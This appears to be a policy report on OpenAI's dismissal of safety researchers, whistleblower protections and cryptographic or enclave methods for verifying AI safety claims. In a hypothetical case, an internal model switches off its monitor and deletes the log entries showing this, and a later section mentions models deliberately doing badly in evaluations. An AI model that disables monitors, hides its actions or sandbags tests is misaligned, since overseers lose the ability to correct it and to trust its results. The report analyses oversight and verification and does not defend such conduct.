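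A clear line was especially hard to draw because the leak concerned a design that hides a model's reasoning. Such a design is a trade secret, but it is also a safety problem, because monitors rely on that reasoning to catch bad behavior. Even the researchers' letter reveals a little about it, since they introduce Korbak by mentioning that he looked for the cause of a drop in "monitorability" in models of Astra's class. A rival could infer that the newest models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that OpenAI thought the change was worth investigating.

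### Are other employees afraid to speak?

Korbak and colleagues worried that the dismissals, and the rumors about them, had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may do so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

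Even if OpenAI's denial is true, other employees may still be afraid. They don't know what the three did, so they can't tell which of their own conversations might get them fired, and a cautious person will avoid any that look similar. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the individuals by publishing the rule it says the three broke and a few examples of what the rule allows.

There is little direct evidence on how much the dismissals have discouraged disagreement. Before them, 394 OpenAI employees were willing to take a public position by signing a petition about pacing AI development. After them, people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI still talked to Mills about its unreleased models, but her main sources were anonymous. If fear of dismissal pushes employees toward anonymous leaks, outsiders will still hear warnings but find them harder to check.

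In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) presents the October dismissals as a warning about self-policing. Six companies have promised the White House they will form internal safety teams, but the members of those teams will be employees too. The companies they check can fire them, and outsiders may be unable to find out why.

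### New rules for talking to evaluators

In November, OpenAI partly answered the request for clearer rules by announcing, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would work inside the company. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, and it did not. But the evaluators will have less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised on September 12.

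Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

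*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip. But it also means that an employee's word carries little public weight without the company's agreement or other evidence.

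Transluce, which will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior, accepted a stricter limit. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will study at least one model used only inside OpenAI but can't publish any results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public could therefore hear about a problem in a released model without learning that an internal model has the same problem.

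The new arrangement is clearer for employees than the one in July, but also narrower. People on the approved list can talk without guessing whether it is allowed, but any other employee who wants to warn Apollo that those people are leaving something out can't do so without OpenAI knowing.

### Who is protected?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter usually called "A Right to Warn". They wrote that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangerous uses of AI are legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information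 about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories didn't describe a particular incident, so readers couldn't judge how serious the problems inside the companies were. The letter also had no legal force. Platformer's commentary on the letter, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, described a familiar cycle in technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team, some of its members speak out, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganization.

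California's SB 53 gave some of these ideas legal force in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

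If a company dismisses an employee after a protected report, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a strong protection, but METR and Greenblatt are not on the list of recipients. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak because of his contact with METR, as he says the company told him, SB 53 probably wouldn't help him.

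The EU's AI Office opened a channel for reports about AI companies in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The law covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. In limited circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example if authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. But it requires a suspected breach, a serious limitation because the AI Act mostly doesn't cover models used only inside a company. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but European law might not stop her American employer from firing her.

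The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect more people than SB 53. It would cover reports of a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure broke no law. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

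| | Who is covered | Protected recipients | Does a lawful but dangerous practice qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter | Current and former employees | Boards, regulators, independent experts and, under conditions, the public | Yes, but the letter is only a request to companies |
| SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can deal with the problem | Yes, if it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
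| EU whistleblower law | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Usually not, though acts that defeat a rule's purpose count |
| Proposed US act | Employees and contractors | Managers, federal authorities, Congress | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

### A researcher with a troubling finding

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at a large AI developer in California reads the logs of an internal model that is rewriting the company's training software. In 4 of 200 runs, the model switched off a monitor and then deleted the log entries that showed this. She tells her manager, who promises to look into it after the next training run starts. She thinks this is too late, because the same model is preparing the data for that run.

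| Listener | What she could tell them | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Everything: the logs, the task, the rate and her objection to the delay | SB 53, if the danger is serious enough; otherwise mainly the company's own policy |
| The attorney general | The same facts, with only the technical detail needed to understand them | SB 53, on the same condition; the trade-secret exception, if she suspects a violation of the law |
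| An outside evaluator | Whatever the company has approved | None under SB 53 |
| The public | Her general opinion, based on facts that are already public | None under SB 53 for confidential details |

She can't easily tell whether her finding meets SB 53's standard. Four altered logs haven't hurt anybody, and under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. She would have to argue that a model that hides its actions while helping to build its successor could eventually lead to a disaster, and a court might find that argument reasonable or too speculative.

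She has a second route if the model's deception counts as a critical safety incident, which the company must report within 15 days. She could ask her manager whether the company has reported it. If it hasn't, she may have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, and her report to the attorney general would rest on a suspected violation rather than a forecast. Before sending anything, she could show the evidence to a lawyer, which the federal trade-secret exception allows on the same condition as a report to an official.

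The evaluator would understand the logs better than most officials, but the researcher would take a greater risk by sending them to the evaluator than to an official. If she worked under Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI and were not on the approved list, Apollo would have to tell the company before discussing the logs with her. She could instead ask her manager to add her to the list, or suggest that the company let evaluators test whether its models tamper with their monitors. Either request would leave a record that the company had a chance to involve somebody independent.

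A public warning is the hardest to get right. If a researcher writes "one of our models turned off its monitor while rewriting our training code", she tells readers something important, but also tells rivals that the model can do that work, and she has probably broken her confidentiality agreement. If she writes that companies shouldn't let AI models work on their successors until outsiders have tested the monitoring, she reveals much less, but readers have no reason to think that anything has happened. Even resigning the same week would disclose something, because people would wonder what she had seen.

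## Can a safety claim be proved without showing the system?

Researchers who leave details out of a public warning and companies that publish redacted reports both have to ask readers to trust them. Cryptography can replace some of that trust with a check that outsiders can run themselves. But each cryptographic method proves only a narrow claim, and none proves that a model is safe.

### Sealing a report with a hash

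The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to recover a text from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

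A developer can use a hash to commit itself to a report that it isn't ready to publish:

1. It writes the full report and adds a long random string.
2. It hashes the two together and publishes only the hash, in a place that records the date.
3. Later, perhaps when the model is obsolete, it publishes the report and the random string.
4. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the hash from step 2.

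If the hashes match, the developer hasn't changed a word since step 2. Hooke's anagram worked on the same principle.

The random string stops people from guessing the text. Suppose a company publishes a report with only one number redacted, how many times a model escaped in 1,000 attempts, and a hash of the full report made without a random string. A rival could fill the gap with every number from 0 to 1,000, hash all 1,001 versions and find the match in seconds on an ordinary computer. If the company adds a secret random string of 128 bits before hashing, the rival has to try about 3.4 × 10^38 strings for each version, which is infeasible.

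A matching hash proves to anyone that the text is unchanged, but not that it was ever true, since a false report has a hash too. According to the documentation for one timestamping tool on the software site PyPI, a timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the test it describes took place afterwards. A company could therefore run a test and then commit to a "prediction" of the result. It could also commit to two contradictory reports and later reveal neither, or reveal only the one that better matched later events if it didn't have to list all its hashes in one place.

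METR and Anthropic could still use this method for redacted assessments with almost no effort. If METR published a hash of the full text along with the redacted version, a parliamentary committee that later obtained the full text could check that nobody had altered it since. If METR hashed each redacted passage separately, with its own random string, Anthropic could reveal the passages one at a time as they stopped being sensitive.

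### Proving which model gave an answer

While a report is sealed, readers can learn nothing about its contents from its hash. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In "provable inference", the hidden data are a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the proof shows that these weights produced a particular reply to a particular prompt.

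The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like the hash of a report. When the model answers a prompt, the developer turns the whole calculation into a huge set of equations that all hold only if every step is correct. A few random checks would probably miss a single broken equation, so the developer encodes the values as polynomials, which spread any error almost everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the checker picks one of 2^124 points at random, the chance of missing the difference is less than one in 10^31.

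In practice, the developer gets the "random" points by hashing what it has already committed to, so it can't choose convenient points and doesn't need a checker to be present.

Researchers first did this with small neural networks. The 2024 paper *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* used several kinds to show that a developer could prove a hidden model's score on a test. Users could later challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from the same model.

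In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype for much larger models. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of one H100 chip's time for the same amount of text, though it reaches this speed by processing many requests together.

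Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. She adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its computer-verified protocol and the code that runs all match.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system and compares the two:

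| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
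| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No |

The overheads aren't strictly comparable, because each team used its own way of running the model as the baseline. The last row matters most for an internal model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable as built suits only models whose weights are already public.

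A default FlashProve proof shows only that the stated next token was the model's top choice. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random sampling usually used to pick among likely tokens, and it can't detect whether somebody cut a reply short.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one token, so at FlashProve's speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one chip. But the checker would see the questions and answers, so a developer that wanted to reveal only the total score would need another proof that it had added up the score correctly.

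The method is much less suited to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which many agents' transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if the proofs could cover transcripts that long, they would show only that a model wrote certain commands in response to certain text, not that the text came from Hugging Face's servers.

Both systems also prove claims about a slightly different model from the one a company normally runs. Ordinary AI calculations involve rounding that can vary between machines, so the provers replace them with exact whole-number calculations. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version of Llama disagreed with the usual one about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version of its main test model disagreed at 13.7%. These differences may hardly affect an average test score, but in a long task a single different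 token can change what the model does from then on.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers this a fundamental flaw and proposes checking random samples of the calculations that the company's servers actually perform. The checks allow for rounding, so the company doesn't need a special version of the model. But at the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times the resources per proof. Song has tested full proofs only on small models, of up to about 4 billion parameters.

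### Running a secret test on a secret model

Secure hardware takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but people have to trust whoever made it. It is usually a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognize the chip's signature. The chip signs a hash of all the software it is running, and this signed hash is called an attestation. Before people send anything, they can check that the hash matches the software they agreed to.

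An enclave lets an evaluator keep its questions secret from the developer while the developer keeps its model secret from the evaluator. Both encrypt their secrets and send them to the enclave, which runs the test, releases only the total scores and then shuts down. Either side may also want to hide some of its code, which could in theory leak the other side's secrets. The enclave therefore lets hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

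*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of this method on a company's private weights and another organization's private test. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The test ran on a single H100 chip, and the enclave added less than 5% computing overhead. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the questions or even its own model's answers.

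Google's main aim was to keep the questions out of future training data. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has seen the questions to a student who has peeked at an exam. Flash Lite was already on sale, so the pilot didn't have to hide what the model could do. The same arrangement could work for an internal model if the model fitted in an enclave, but the largest models' weights take up several terabytes. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on ways to verify AI development, describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for models of that size.

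An earlier trial suggests that agreeing on a test may take longer than running it. In 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined tested GPT-2, standing in for a secret model, on five rows of biology data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the calculation. A real evaluation would involve more code and probably more legal review.

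An enclave's security depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not colluding to break it. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had one fewer independent company to rely on. The workshop summary also warns that enclaves give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which are easiest for whoever houses the chips. Ordinary mistakes can also defeat an enclave's protection. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) reports 28 problems in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after fingerprinting its software, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the fingerprint.

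*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a reader can choose which one to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves has an independent 2% chance of being insecure. The chance that all three are insecure, leaving the reader with no sound result, is less than one in 100,000. But the model could leak from any insecure enclave, and the chance that there is at least one is about 6%.

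In this design, the enclave also publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. Users can then check whether the model they are using is the one that was tested. The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, which cost 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. Google's pilot suggests that most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors.

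### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) called these systems' shared aim "structured transparency" before any of them existed. A system has structured transparency if it enforces agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard learn that a bag is safe without seeing inside it.

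Proving a safety claim without showing the system is usually hard. People who share information lose control over what the recipient does with it, and they often can't share one fact without revealing others. A driver's license proves its owner's age but also shows the address, and a doorman wouldn't accept a date of birth cut out of the card. Similarly, a safety warning is hard to prove without revealing other facts about the system. Showing everything to a trusted overseer, such as METR, avoids this problem, but somebody else then has to watch the well-informed overseer.

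The framework has five parts, which apply to a double-blind test as follows:

| Part | What it requires | In a double-blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody sees the data during the calculation | The enclave encrypts the model and the questions |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out the hidden data from the result | Only total scores leave the enclave |
| Input verification | The data come from the right source | A hash can identify the weights |
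| Output verification | The calculation was the right one | The attestation identifies the software |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Both sides approve the code before it runs |

Output privacy is the hardest part to provide for a safety finding. Encryption can hide a model's weights completely, but the developer may also want to hide how capable the model is, which is what a capability test is meant to show.

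### What a proof leaves open

Rivals can learn from a proved score as they can from any published score. A developer can reveal less by proving only that the score is below some limit. In principle, Anthropic could have proved that Model 2 solved fewer than 85% of the problems in CoBench without showing anyone the model, the problems or the exact score. But proof makes a disclosure more informative to rivals, because they no longer have to wonder whether the company is exaggerating.

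A proof also can't show that the test was the right one. Readers would still have to decide whether CoBench measures what it takes to replace Anthropic's technical staff, and whether 85% is a sensible limit.

A proof also can't show that the model tried its best. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately do badly in evaluations. If a model did this, the proof would still correctly confirm that the low score came from that model. An enclave that releases only totals could make the problem worse, because the evaluator couldn't check the model's reasoning for signs that it had recognized the test. The two sides could agree to release some of the reasoning, but this would reveal more about the model.

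The model in use may also differ from the one tested. Customers of a public model could ask for a proof with every reply, and an evaluator could use these proofs to confirm that it had tested the model on sale. But only the company's own staff and systems receive an internal model's replies. A developer could prove an excellent safety score for one internal model and let another write its training code. To rule that out, an inspector would have to account for all of the company's chips. Researchers at the workshop discussed measuring the chips' power use and testing what is in their memory, but many of the methods on the program weren't ready for large-scale use.

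Much of the evidence about risk depends on human judgment rather than calculation. In METR's November assessment, a proof could have shown that a stated formula, applied to hidden scores, gave a particular acceleration, but not that METR had chosen the right formula. The main finding was also a judgment by METR's staff, as Brinsa notes, and was based partly on interviews. METR could publish a hash of its interview notes to prove later that it hadn't rewritten them, but readers would still have to decide whether the people interviewed were right.
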